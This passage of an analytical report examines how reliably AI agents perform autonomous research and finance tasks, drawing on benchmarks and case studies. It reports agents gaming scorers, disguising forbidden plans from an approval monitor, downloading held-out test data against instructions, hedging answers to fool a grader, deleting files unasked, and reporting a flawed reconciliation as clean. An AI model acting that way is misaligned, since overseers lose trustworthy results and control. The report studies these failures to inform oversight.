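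OpenAI's second post on *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November and subtitled "The jagged frontier", describes where agents' performance remains uneven. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the research tasks delegated to them that take people two to four hours. This is compatible with the September announcement, because an agent can complete some tasks that take several days and still fail most that take an afternoon. But a manager who had heard only about the research intern would probably check agents' work too little.

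OpenAI also tracks how much code its researchers change and how many experiments they run. These figures measure the activity of people and agents, and more activity does not always mean better research. OpenAI warned in September that overall progress will probably not keep pace with such measures because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

Google is more cautious. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. Some components are becoming automated, but humans remain involved.

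Anthropic has made less evidence public. METR examined how much AI speeds up research at the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can read METR's main conclusions but cannot check how well the evidence supports them.

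An agent that often fails when working alone can still save a person a lot of time. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which gives an AI model extra training. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The study compares two models and does not show how either group would have done without AI. The task also had a clear measure of success, the script's running time, so the gain may be smaller on work where people can disagree about what counts as better.

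### Is the gap between benchmarks and real work as large as it looks?

Naam used the OpenAI and Google data to argue that well-known forecasts greatly overestimate what agents can do on real research. At an 80% success rate, he puts the horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark at 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He also gives much larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, based on an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on September 1. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

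The larger ratios are less fair because they compare the best models available with whatever each company's staff were using. The ratios of 33 and 41 match each company's figure to the model its staff were using. The choice of model alone changes the ratios by a factor of about four.

Even in the matched comparison, the benchmark horizon is an estimate. Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the horizon that METR would be expected to find. If OpenAI's internal horizon is 12 minutes, a ratio of 33 implies a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours at 80% success. Estimates of horizons that long depend on long tasks, and METR had timed people on few of those in its January suite. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error in human times of a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would change the ratio to about 14 or about 76, so it could not explain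 the whole gap.

A bigger problem is that METR times skilled people who are new to the task, while the OpenAI figures describe how long tasks take researchers, who presumably know their own projects. If newcomers to OpenAI's work also needed 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, as they did on METR's own software, a task that takes an insider 12 minutes would take a newcomer between 1 and 3.6 hours. The ratio of 33 would then fall to between about 2 and 7.

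Some real assignments may also be impossible, or too vague to complete as written. METR corrects or removes tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, but nobody does this for a researcher's daily requests. If 10% of the tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. This cuts the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.3 on the curve derived from GPT-5's results in the previous section. If 15% are impossible, the factor is 5.5, and if more than 20% are, the agent cannot reach 80%.

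OpenAI's figures are consistent with this explanation. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, about ten times the 12-minute horizon at 80%. In METR's tests, the 50% horizon was only about five times the 80% horizon. If one request in ten were impossible, GPT-5's curve would give a ratio of nearly ten. The larger ratio in OpenAI's figures suggests that many failures on short tasks have little to do with length, though it doesn't prove that a tenth of the requests are impossible. Unclear instructions or missing files could have the same effect, and the two OpenAI figures may not describe exactly the same agents.

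If one request in ten is impossible and newcomers take five times as long as insiders, the gap shrinks from 33 to about 3. If newcomers take 18 times as long, it disappears. But the gap could be larger across all of a researcher's work than on delegated tasks, because researchers probably keep back some tasks they expect an agent to fail.

Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of real assignment an agent can handle. His ratios are much weaker evidence that benchmarks exaggerate agents' ability by a factor of 33 or 41, since differences in how people were timed and a few bad requests could account for most of the gap. The internal figures are still more useful for supervising agents, because when an agent responds to an impossible request with something that looks finished, someone needs to catch the error, whoever was at fault. If one in five assignments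 of about ten minutes fails, a rule that exempts short tasks from checking will let many errors through.

Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. This comparison is stronger than the ratios in one respect, because a constant difference in how people's time is measured would not affect it. But OpenAI said in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If October's two-hour tasks were harder than June's, growth in the internal horizon would understate how much the agents had improved. Repeating a test like Epoch's on the same tasks would avoid this problem, as long as the test keeps the tasks that models have mastered.

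## What happens when agents run a research project from data to results?

Agents can now take a research project from a dataset or a broad topic to a written report with nobody checking the intermediate steps. In most documented cases, the code ran and many of the individual findings were right. The worst errors were in steps that no program tested, such as keeping test data separate from training data or deciding what a result meant. People also did more than the word "autonomous" suggests, mainly by choosing which of the agent's many outputs to keep.

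### A machine-written paper passes peer review

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built The AI Scientist to do machine-learning research and write it up. In 2025 the company submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops accept more preliminary research than the main conference does, and this one accepted about 70% of submissions. The system's models are now out of date, but its developers published an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

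Given the workshop's theme, the system proposed hypotheses, wrote and ran the code, plotted the results and wrote the papers. Nobody edited the code or the text. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the staff "merely gave it the broad topic" and picked three papers to submit. The technical report, *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), describes more human selection. After the system proposed about twenty ideas, the team changed the instructions to get more applied ones, and the system proposed about twenty more. The team chose three of these roughly forty ideas, ran the system several times on each and submitted the best manuscript for each idea.

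The report compares this selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready for review. Selection is a form of oversight, so these three submissions don't show how often an unselected run would produce an acceptable paper.

Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three AI-generated papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that the organisers made no final decision because Sakana had agreed in advance to withdraw the paper, but told the team they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

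The paper reported that the system had tried to make a neural network generalise better by penalising large changes between its representations of successive symbols, but had found no clear benefit. When Sakana's team read the code, they found that about 57% of the test examples were also in the training data. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a longer version of the paper, explains that the overlap arose because the code drew both sets at random from the same generator and never checked for duplicates.

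An overlap that large can hide a real improvement. Suppose a model answers every repeated example correctly. If a new method raises its accuracy on unseen examples from 50% to 70%, its test score rises only from 78.5% to 87.1%. This matters for a paper whose main claim is that the method did not help.

The paper also had other mistakes. One caption misdescribed a graph, and another figure contradicted the text. The paper described the penalty so unclearly that readers might think it applied to the network's hidden states (its internal memory), when the code applied it to the input representations. One workshop reviewer made this mistake in their summary and recommended acceptance. Sakana's team does not report that any reviewer raised the duplicated data, which nobody could have seen in the manuscript. Rerunning the code would not have revealed it either, because it would have produced the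 same flawed result.

Sakana also built an automated reviewer, which Lu and colleagues compare with human reviewers on past conference papers. Both have a balanced accuracy of 66%, the average of their success rates on accepted and rejected papers, but the program is more lenient. It accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, whereas human reviewers in an earlier experiment made that mistake 17% of the time. The humans turned down 52% of the papers that should have passed, compared with 17% for the program. The two groups reviewed different papers, so the comparison is rough. Still, a journal that replaced its reviewers with this program would probably let through far more weak papers.

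### Sound analyses and doubtful conclusions

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name from the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective. It then works for up to 12 hours, writing about 42,000 lines of code and reading about 1,500 papers. The scientist cannot redirect it until the run ends. Every statement in the final reports links to the code or paper it is based on.

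To measure accuracy, the team asked expert scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports. The scientists could not see Kosmos's code or references, so they had to repeat the analysis or search the literature themselves. They supported 79.4% of the statements overall. They supported 85.5% of those based on data analysis and 82.1% of those based on the literature, but only 57.9% of those that combined or interpreted results.

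These percentages correspond to 47 of 55 analysis statements, 23 of 28 literature statements and 11 of 19 interpretations. With only 19 interpretations, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The lower rate for interpretations is still believable, because evaluators noted that Kosmos tends to make claims that are too strong, and its developers say it confuses statistical significance with scientific value.

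In one of their examples, Kosmos analysed brain chemicals from mice that had been cooled, and it closely reproduced findings that a human team had not yet published. It concluded that the brain was recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Unlike the human team, it also ruled out the possibility that the brain was making new ones from scratch. But testing that possibility requires measurements of how fast the chemicals form, and the data only covered their levels at a single moment. The calculation was correct, so a program that checked the code would have found no error.

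A typical Kosmos finding includes 25 claims. At the measured accuracy, about five would be wrong, and the reader doesn't know which. The links let readers check each claim, but Mitchener and colleagues know of no automated way to judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

People shaped the results both before and after the run. Early trials gave different findings depending on how scientists had prepared the data. In one study of proteins in diseased brain cells, the team compared the reports after 8 and 35 rounds, preferred the earlier one, rewrote its titles and summaries, and had Kosmos produce a final report from those. The team then had an agent test the main claim five times on the same data, and all five runs agreed. This shows that the calculation is stable, but testing whether the finding holds elsewhere requires new data. The team tested another Kosmos finding, about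 ageing neurons, on a different research group's dataset and found the same effect, but smaller.

AutoDiscovery, a system from the nonprofit Ai2, chooses its own hypotheses by looking for surprising results. It prompts a language model several times to estimate how likely a hypothesis is to be true, tests the hypothesis on the data, and prompts the model again. The surprise score is based on how much the model's estimates change, so an oncologist may find a high-scoring result obvious or irrelevant to treatment.

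In *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, Majumder, Linak and colleagues first ran an AI system without guidance on records from 1,097 breast cancer patients. It tested 100 hypotheses and classed 27 as positive, meaning that the model assigned them a higher probability after the test than before. The researchers judged none of them clinically useful. A breast cancer specialist then spent about four hours writing short notes on the positive ones, which the team used to guide a second run of 500 hypotheses. One of the most surprising results was that two genes that mark an immune response were more active in lobular tumours than in the more common ductal tumours. Several immunotherapy trials have excluded lobular tumours.

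Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) says the system became much more useful once researchers added their own knowledge. The two runs are weak evidence for this, because the second was five times as long. The team followed up only one of the second run's 500 findings. At that rate, a run of 100 would find nothing useful about 82% of the time, even if adding that knowledge made no difference.

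The checks on the finding were also uneven. In a second group of patients, both genes were slightly more active in lobular tumours, with a median of 5.54 against 5.48 for one gene. The team then stained tissue from 12 lobular tumours and found more of the relevant immune cells than in normal breast tissue. This confirms that the cells are there, but the staining did not include ductal tumours, so it did not test the original claim, which compared the two tumour types. The evidence is good enough to support Majumder and colleagues' modest recommendation that trials test immunotherapy in these patients.

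### Research with a score to improve

Agents need less guidance when they can measure progress themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small AI models. People chose the ten problems, validated their tests and wrote the rules. Five agents then worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score from a separate program.

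Each of the ten problems had one test that the agents never saw, and the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten of these tests. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after a trial, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

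Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference in 30 runs compared with 30 unguided ones. The tasks were different from Ai2's, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Ai2's experience. An agent can find out which ideas work when a program scores every attempt, but AutoDiscovery could not learn from the breast cancer data which findings would matter to a doctor.

Scoring also gives agents an incentive to cheat. Monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In ten it built training data that copied a test's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that approved methods (some cases involved more than one of these). Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its problem. However, the true rate could be higher, because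 the monitor also ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and may have missed tricks that the model doesn't classify as cheating.

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to problems that already have tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much safety research depends on judgments that are hard to supervise, and that agents and people could both miss the same systematic errors, leaving developers confident in an unsafe model. The ten problems avoid this difficulty because people had already agreed on how to measure them.

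In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested a partly supervised system, in which agents work alone on one hypothesis at a time and a scientist chooses, edits or replaces the next one. In one task, the system had to predict how mutations change the way a protein works. The scientist guided it towards modelling the mutations' effects directly, while an unguided version mostly combined the scores of existing predictors. The guided version's predictions had a median correlation of 0.551 with laboratory measurements, against 0.531 for the unguided version, and were better on 134 of 217 sets of measurements. The gain is real but small, and it comes from one scientist and one pair of runs.

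More seriously, the agent in the unguided run had downloaded the held-out test data, although its instructions forbade this. A separate audit agent, which can search the complete record of a run, traced the download to a particular round. The team restored the saved state from the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the later rounds. They also had to exclude Kosmos from the same comparison because it had retrieved the test's answers from the internet.

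A leaked test is hard to notice from the outside because it looks like success. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to block the agents from the held-out data. A payment tool that cannot run without approval works on the same principle, and the two cases suggest that an instruction alone is not enough. Without the saved states, the team would have had to discard the whole run or guess how far the leak had spread.

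### When the experiment is physical

The mistakes described so far can be undone by rerunning code. In a laboratory, a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a less visible problem with liquid-handling robots. If a step fails and the robot's log doesn't show it, the bad data go into the model that chooses the next experiments, and the error grows with each round.

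In *LabApprentice*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) addressed both risks on a real laboratory bench. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the programs that moved a robot arm to pour, heat and measure. After each step, the agent had to record the presumed result before checking it with an instrument. In one run, it recorded that it was holding a lid, but the camera showed the lid lying on the bench, so it picked the lid up again. In another, it measured how much water still arrived after it stopped pouring, and learned to stop 0.8 grams early. The tolerance was half a gram, so the extra water could have spoiled the sample.

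A check on the final product would have shown that something was wrong, but not where. It could also have been too lenient. The longest task was a four-hour procedure that produced two samples of a conductive gel. One matched a gel a person had made from the same recipe, and the other was 58% more conductive. Both were within the range other researchers have reported, so the agent's work passed.

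Xu and colleagues passed every movement of the arm through a safety program separate from the agent. It blocked any movement that was too fast or beyond the arm's limits, and it always obeyed a command to stop. A human operator switched the arm on, refilled containers, changed cables and checked the bench when the agent asked. However, the program avoided only the obstacles that the agent had listed, so the arm could hit a beaker that the agent had overlooked. The tasks mostly involved water, salt solution and moderate heat, so they are weak evidence about how the same arrangement would work with toxic or explosive materials.

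### How strong is each check?

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, use the term "verification gap" for the difference between what agents produce and what anyone can confirm. They examined 24 research systems, mostly in computing. About 20 had released their code, but only nine had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. In nine systems, results fed into the next experiment without a person involved. Seven of these relied on mechanical checks such as rerunning code. Only one had outside confirmation from a physical experiment, a materials system that predates language models.

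They also rank types of checks by how reliably a pass shows that the claim is true and how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right. Formal proof ranks first, followed by tests a program can run, then physical experiments or simulations. Expert judgment is near the bottom, and a model's opinion of its own work is last. The table applies this ranking to the cases above.

| Case | Strongest check | Kind of check | What the check could miss |
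|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryAgent's protein predictor | Score on withheld measurements | Program | Answers the agent had downloaded |
| Anthropic's alignment researchers | Held-out tests | Program, sometimes with a model as judge | Bad behaviour that nobody had a test for |
| LabApprentice | Instrument readings after each step | Experiment | Obstacles the agent had not listed |
| AutoDiscovery | Second group of patients, then stained tissue | New data and experiment | Whether immunotherapy helps these patients |
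| Kosmos | Scientists repeating the work | Expert judgment | Whether the analysis was worth doing |
| The AI Scientist | Peer review of the manuscript | Expert judgment | Errors visible only in the code |

None of these projects could use formal proof. A proof checker such as Lean rejects a faulty argument, however persuasive, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

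The ranking is much more useful for judging how easily an agent could fool a check than for deciding which check a project needs. All 27 of AutoDiscovery's first positive results had passed an automated test, but an expert found that none was useful. Peer reviewers could judge whether Sakana's question was interesting, but they could not see the training data. Ding and colleagues similarly argue that a person can verify only the layer of the work they can observe. A manager deciding where to put a reviewer should therefore ask what the existing checks cannot detect, because a second check of the same kind may add very little.

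### Is a pipeline only as reliable as its weakest check?

Because errors compound across dependent steps, the result is usually less reliable than the weakest step. If a conclusion needs a correct data analysis, a correct reading of the literature and a correct interpretation, and errors are independent, Kosmos's accuracy rates give it a chance of

$$0.855 \times 0.821 \times 0.579 \approx 0.41$$

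This may be too pessimistic, since scientists who rejected an interpretation may already have been counting errors in the analysis it was based on. In that case, the figure would be closer to 58%.

Effort is still best spent on the weakest step. Raising the accuracy of the analysis from 85.5% to 99% would raise the result from 41% to only 47%, while raising the accuracy of interpretation from 57.9% to 80% would raise it to 56%. A research group may be tempted to improve the analysis instead, because programs can test code with little human effort, while better interpretation takes an expert's time.

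But a strong check at the end can make up for weak ones earlier, provided it tests the conclusion directly. Suppose a system produces 100 conclusions and 41 are right. If an experiment confirms all 41 and wrongly confirms a tenth of the other 59, about 47 pass, and 87% of those are right. This holds whether the original errors were in the data, the code or the interpretation. This is why testing AutoDiscovery's conclusions on a second group of patients is more useful than reading its code again.

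The final check works only if it is independent of the earlier steps. A test score from leaked data does not confirm a result, however carefully someone calculates it. The final check also comes too late to prevent an irreversible mistake, so a laboratory still needs checks before each hazardous step. Relying on the final check is expensive too, because 59 of the 100 experiments in the example test wrong conclusions.

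### Why validation may now limit science

Google DeepMind argues that agents have made hypotheses plentiful and easy to produce, but that testing them still takes laboratory space, money and time. If agents propose ten times as many hypotheses and laboratories can't test any more than before, most of the extra ideas will have to wait to be tested. Google DeepMind therefore wants governments to fund more experimental facilities and automated laboratories.

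The AutoDiscovery project fits this description. The system took about four minutes and 19 cents to generate and test a hypothesis on existing data, while the specialist needed about ten minutes to comment on one. At that pace, reviewing all 108 positive results from the second run would have taken 18 hours, not counting any laboratory work. Majumder and colleagues say they lacked the resources to validate every surprising hypothesis and expect some to be wrong.

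Mathematics and computer science are partial exceptions, because computers can check many of the results. But Thang Luong of Google DeepMind warns of "proof indigestion", where AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true, but mathematicians still need time to understand it and decide what to work on next.

Generating hypotheses is not a solved problem, although Google DeepMind has an interest in describing it as one because it builds agents that do this. Better hypotheses also reduce the number of experiments needed. In the example above, each correct conclusion takes about 2.4 experiments. If 60 of the 100 conclusions were right instead of 41, it would take about 1.7. Google DeepMind's own example supports this. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose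 two, and neither worked in tests on human liver cells. The company's Co-Scientist system suggested three, and two of them blocked the scarring. Five drugs are far too few to compare Peltz with Co-Scientist, but the results show why choosing which drugs to test matters as much as having the capacity to test them.

Automated laboratories can remove much of the bottleneck when a machine can measure success quickly. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments, Ginkgo's robots carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. After more than 36,000 experiments, the cost per gram was 40% below the previous best, although Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost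 benchmark*, cautions that the AI was not solely responsible for the gain. Robots can't test the breast cancer finding this way, because doctors would have to treat patients and follow them, probably for years, to learn whether immunotherapy helps.

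## What happens when agents do finance work?

A faulty trading program can lose money within seconds, but a lender that lets an agent approve loans may not learn for years which borrowers cannot repay. Most of the detailed public tests cover bookkeeping and analysis. On these, the best models get most details right but still hand in work with serious mistakes. Banks say they keep the most consequential decisions for people, though they publish little about how well their own agents perform.

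### What an error costs and when it shows

The table gives a typical serious error for each of six kinds of finance work. Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same money and explaining any difference, and the month-end close means completing a month's accounts.

| Work | A serious error | When someone is likely to notice | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation and month-end close | A cost in the wrong account | At the next audit, or never | A correcting entry, or new accounts if the old ones are out |
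| Analysis and valuation | An inflated price for a takeover target | Months after the deal | Usually nothing can reverse the deal |
| Credit decisions | A loan to someone who cannot repay | When payments stop | Debt collection, often with a loss |
| Customer checks | An account for a money launderer | When the authorities investigate | Closing the account, and perhaps a fine |
| Payments | A transfer to a fraudster | Within days or weeks, when the real supplier asks for its money | The cooperation of the receiving bank |
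| Trading | The same order sent repeatedly | Within seconds or minutes | Selling the unwanted shares at the market price |

If an agent wrongly approves a loan, the lender eventually sees the missed payments. If it wrongly refuses one, the applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the lender's records contain no sign of a mistake. In customer checks, wrongful approvals are the errors that stay hidden, because honest customers complain when a bank turns them away, but criminals don't complain when it accepts them.

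In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026), Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells software for such decisions, recommends testing an agent on past cases with known outcomes before using it. A lender could learn from this test whether the agent approves loans that went bad, but not whether it is right to approve people the lender's staff refused, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

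Wehmeyer also warns that a company can automate a larger share of its cases while losing money on bad loans or claims. Suppose a lender stops reviewing 200 loans a month and saves €40 on each, or €8,000 in total. If a bad loan costs €10,000 on average, a rise of 0.4 percentage points in the share of bad loans cancels the saving. The losses appear much later than the saving, which the lender sees in the first month.

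### How one wrong entry reaches the annual accounts

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that an agent was supposed to find as an invented Philadelphia law firm closed its books for December 2024. The firm had paid outside lawyers $23,500 for work on a client's case and recorded the payments as an expense, in account 5000. Under an addendum on cost recovery, the firm should treat them as money advanced for the client, so they belong in account 1300, an asset account.

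The agent, running on the model Muse Spark 1.1, had to reconcile the firm's list of client advances with its main ledger and look for misclassified costs. The list and account 1300 both showed a balance of zero. The agent reported that the two agreed and that the ledger needed no adjustment, but they agreed only because both left out the same $23,500.

If nobody catches the error, the firm's profit for 2024 is 23,500 dollars too low, and so are its assets. The usual checks don't reveal it. Total debits still equal total credits because the entry is a debit in either account, and the bank reconciliation still works because the firm did pay that amount. The firm then calculates the partners' shares from the low profit, so a partner entitled to 20% is credited with 4,700 dollars too little. The error also makes the case look less profitable than it was, and the low profit may go into a tax return.

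Suppose the client repays the money in 2025. Account 1300 contains nothing for the repayment to cancel, so a bookkeeper may record it as income. Profit for 2025 is then $23,500 too high, and anyone comparing the two years in the published accounts sees growth that did not happen. One entry moving the cost between accounts would have fixed the error in December. A year later, the firm has to correct two sets of accounts and explain to its partners why their shares have changed.

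The agent found the lawyers' bills but never opened the addendum. It also found three mislabelled items worth 2,950 dollars, which could make its report look more thorough than it was. A manager who read only the report would see matching totals and a small correction. A more useful checkpoint would list every bill on such cases that the firm recorded as an expense, next to the document that justifies doing so. A program could compile the list in seconds, and an accountant would need to read only the entries with a missing or doubtful document.

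### Can agents close the books?

The law firm's reconciliation is a public sample task from APEX-Accounting, a test that the data company Mercor built with the finance software company Ramp. The July 2026 version had 160 private tasks set in ten invented companies. Forty-two accounting experts wrote the tasks and about 14 marking criteria for each. An agent receives a short request, finds the files it needs (7.5 on average) and submits an answer, which another AI model marks against each criterion.

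In July, the best model met 56.4% of the criteria. Completing whole tasks was much harder. Nine models tried every task eight times, and none got more than 21.5% of the tasks fully right even once. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent, with 2.6% of tasks fully right in all eight attempts. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* gives a top score of 71.5% in November. That score is for a revised set of 100 tasks, so the rise from 56.4% is only a rough measure of progress.

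That 71.5% is also a share of criteria. The revised tasks have about 15 criteria each, and if an agent met each one independently with a probability of 71.5%, its chance of meeting all of them would be

$$0.715^{15} \approx 0.0065$$

or less than 1%. In practice, an agent that understands a task tends to meet many of its criteria together, so the true share is probably higher. Mercor says only that the best models fully complete a small share of tasks on the first try. An accountant who received a typical answer would have to find about four wrong or missing items out of 15.

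The figure of 2.6% for eight perfect attempts understates the agents' reliability, because the marking model makes mistakes too. When human experts judged that an answer met a criterion, the marking model agreed 97.4% of the time. On the median task, which has ten criteria, it would therefore give a perfect answer full marks only about 77% of the time. A perfect agent would get full marks eight times in a row on only 12% of such tasks if the marking mistakes were random, or on 77% if they were the same every time. Marking errors can only partly explain why 58% of the tasks were never fully solved by any model.

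Benchek and colleagues also chose companies with tasks that three leading models had done badly on, so everyday bookkeeping is probably easier than the test. They left out tasks that require a person's help. A junior accountant who was unsure about the outside lawyers' bills could have asked a colleague, but the agent had to decide for itself.

The agents' mistakes were mostly in judgment. The researchers classified 74 failures by the three best models. None came from misusing a tool, and reasoning errors made up 59% to 79% of the failures for each model. In one case, Claude Fable 5 released 15,000 dollars of restricted donations because it accepted a programme director's report as the donor's written permission. A payment system that only checks for an attached document would have allowed the release, so someone has to read the document. Improving the harness, the software around the model,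 made little difference. One modelled on Ramp's own raised scores by only 1.2 percentage points on average.

Two models can also make the same mistake. In a task about moving finished goods out of production, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 both took a cost from the same wrong source and made the same kind of posting error. A second model can still help as a reviewer, because models differ in which tasks they solve. Claude Fable 5 fully solved 16 tasks that Muse Spark 1.1 never did, and Muse Spark solved 18 that Fable never did. An organisation could send disagreements between two models to an accountant, but it should not treat agreement as proof that the work is correct.

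The amount of text a model produces may be another useful signal. Raising the spending limit improved scores, but under a fixed limit, models tended to score lower on tasks that cost more. Benchek and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since hard tasks take more work and still go wrong more often. A finance team could therefore send unusually expensive runs to a reviewer first. This would not have been enough for the law firm, because a run costs less when the agent skips a document.

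### Why does the same model score 84% on one test and 11% on another?

Agents score much higher on APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. To build it, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (*APEX-Agents*, 2026) had professionals act out client projects for five to ten days, producing about 166 files per project. They then wrote tasks based on the files. In one, the agent must calculate a company's price-earnings ratio from the share price in a valuation model and the earnings per share in the company's annual accounts. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion.

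In the first results, from January, the best model passed 24.0% of tasks on a single attempt, 36.7% at least once in eight attempts and 13.4% all eight times. Mercor then found that models were raising their scores by giving several answers to one question, since the marking model checked only whether the right one was included. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that gives such answers no credit, with tasks rewritten so that each has a single correct answer that the agent can find in the files. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 68.6% of the new version's tasks on a single attempt.

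Hedging between answers is less harmful in practice than on a test, provided the user notices it. An analyst who presents two valuations and says which assumption separates them shows the manager what to check. The danger is an agent that picks one without saying so. When a manager wants one figure, though, hedging leaves the manager to make the choice, which takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

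GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model in September, passing 56.3% of tasks in all four attempts. No model passed more than 68.6% of tasks on a single attempt, so if attempts were independent, a model would have passed at most 22% of tasks all four times. As in METR's tests, models tended to get the same result each time they tried a given task. When results varied, one cause was that a model searched the project's emails for the client's preferences in one attempt but not in the next. GPT-5.6 Sol searched them in only about 15% of its runs. A monitoring program can easily check whether an agent opened the emails, but not whether the agent understood them.

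By late November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 84.2%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. The page does not label the measure, but it is probably the share of tasks passed in full, as in September. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* lists top scores of 86.9% for investment banking, 95.3% for consulting and 76.7% for law. If the banking score counts only tasks passed in full, the best model fails about one in eight.

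Gemini 4 Carbon's results on four tests show how little a single score says about finance work.

| Test | Kind of work | What the score counts | Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and law | Probably tasks that meet every criterion | 84.2% |
| APEX-Accounting | Bookkeeping and month-end close | Criteria met | 70.7% |
| τ³-Banking | Customer support at a bank | Tasks completed correctly | 55.7% |
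| GDPx | Eleven fields, including finance and trading | Tasks, with all-or-nothing marking in finance | 10.9% |

τ³-Banking, from the company Sierra and Princeton University, has an agent handle requests such as disputed charges under rules spread over about 700 documents. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* explains that another model plays the customer and that programs check the bank's database afterwards. The work is therefore mostly verifiable, but even the leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored only 59.8%. A bank could use the same kind of check on real requests by comparing the account before and after the agent's work. It would still need to know what the account should look like, which the test's designers had worked out in advance.

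In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks from 14 specialist data suppliers. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score, 19.3%. This score is an average over eleven fields, from chip design to quantitative trading, so it is not a success rate for finance tasks. Some models also lose points in biology and cybersecurity because their safety filters block the task. Kan and colleagues call the finance tasks extremely difficult, and they use partial credit in one ranking because all-or-nothing marking separates the models too little. If the fields are about equal in size, each has only about 19 tasks, and a single task changes a model's score in that field by about five points.

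The tests differ mainly in how they chose their tasks. Mercor rewrote its banking tasks to remove ambiguity, and the original versions averaged fewer than three criteria each. GDPx selects work at the limit of what models can do. A real finance department handles both kinds, along with many requests where nobody has written down what the client prefers. The 84% figure is a better guide to well-defined calculations with all the documents on file, and an organisation should expect a lower score on anything vaguer.

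Mercor's business is another reason for caution. It publishes the tests and also sells training data, advertising more than 50,000 expert-written tasks as "ready to train on today". Low scores help it sell that data, and a model trained on similar tasks may improve more on the test than on real work. APEX-Agents is also fully public, so developers can train models on its tasks. Mercor keeps the main APEX-Accounting tasks private, which makes that score harder to inflate. None of this shows that the results are wrong, and Mercor did correct the hedging that had raised scores. But the rise from 24% to 84% in ten months reflects better models, clearer tasks and possibly training on similar tasks, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much each contributed.

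In 36 of the January study's 30,720 runs, or about one in 850, an agent deleted a file without being asked to. At that rate, a department running a hundred such tasks a day would see a deletion every week or two. This finding is easier to act on, because read-only access to source documents would prevent the deletions without any human review.

### What banks let agents do

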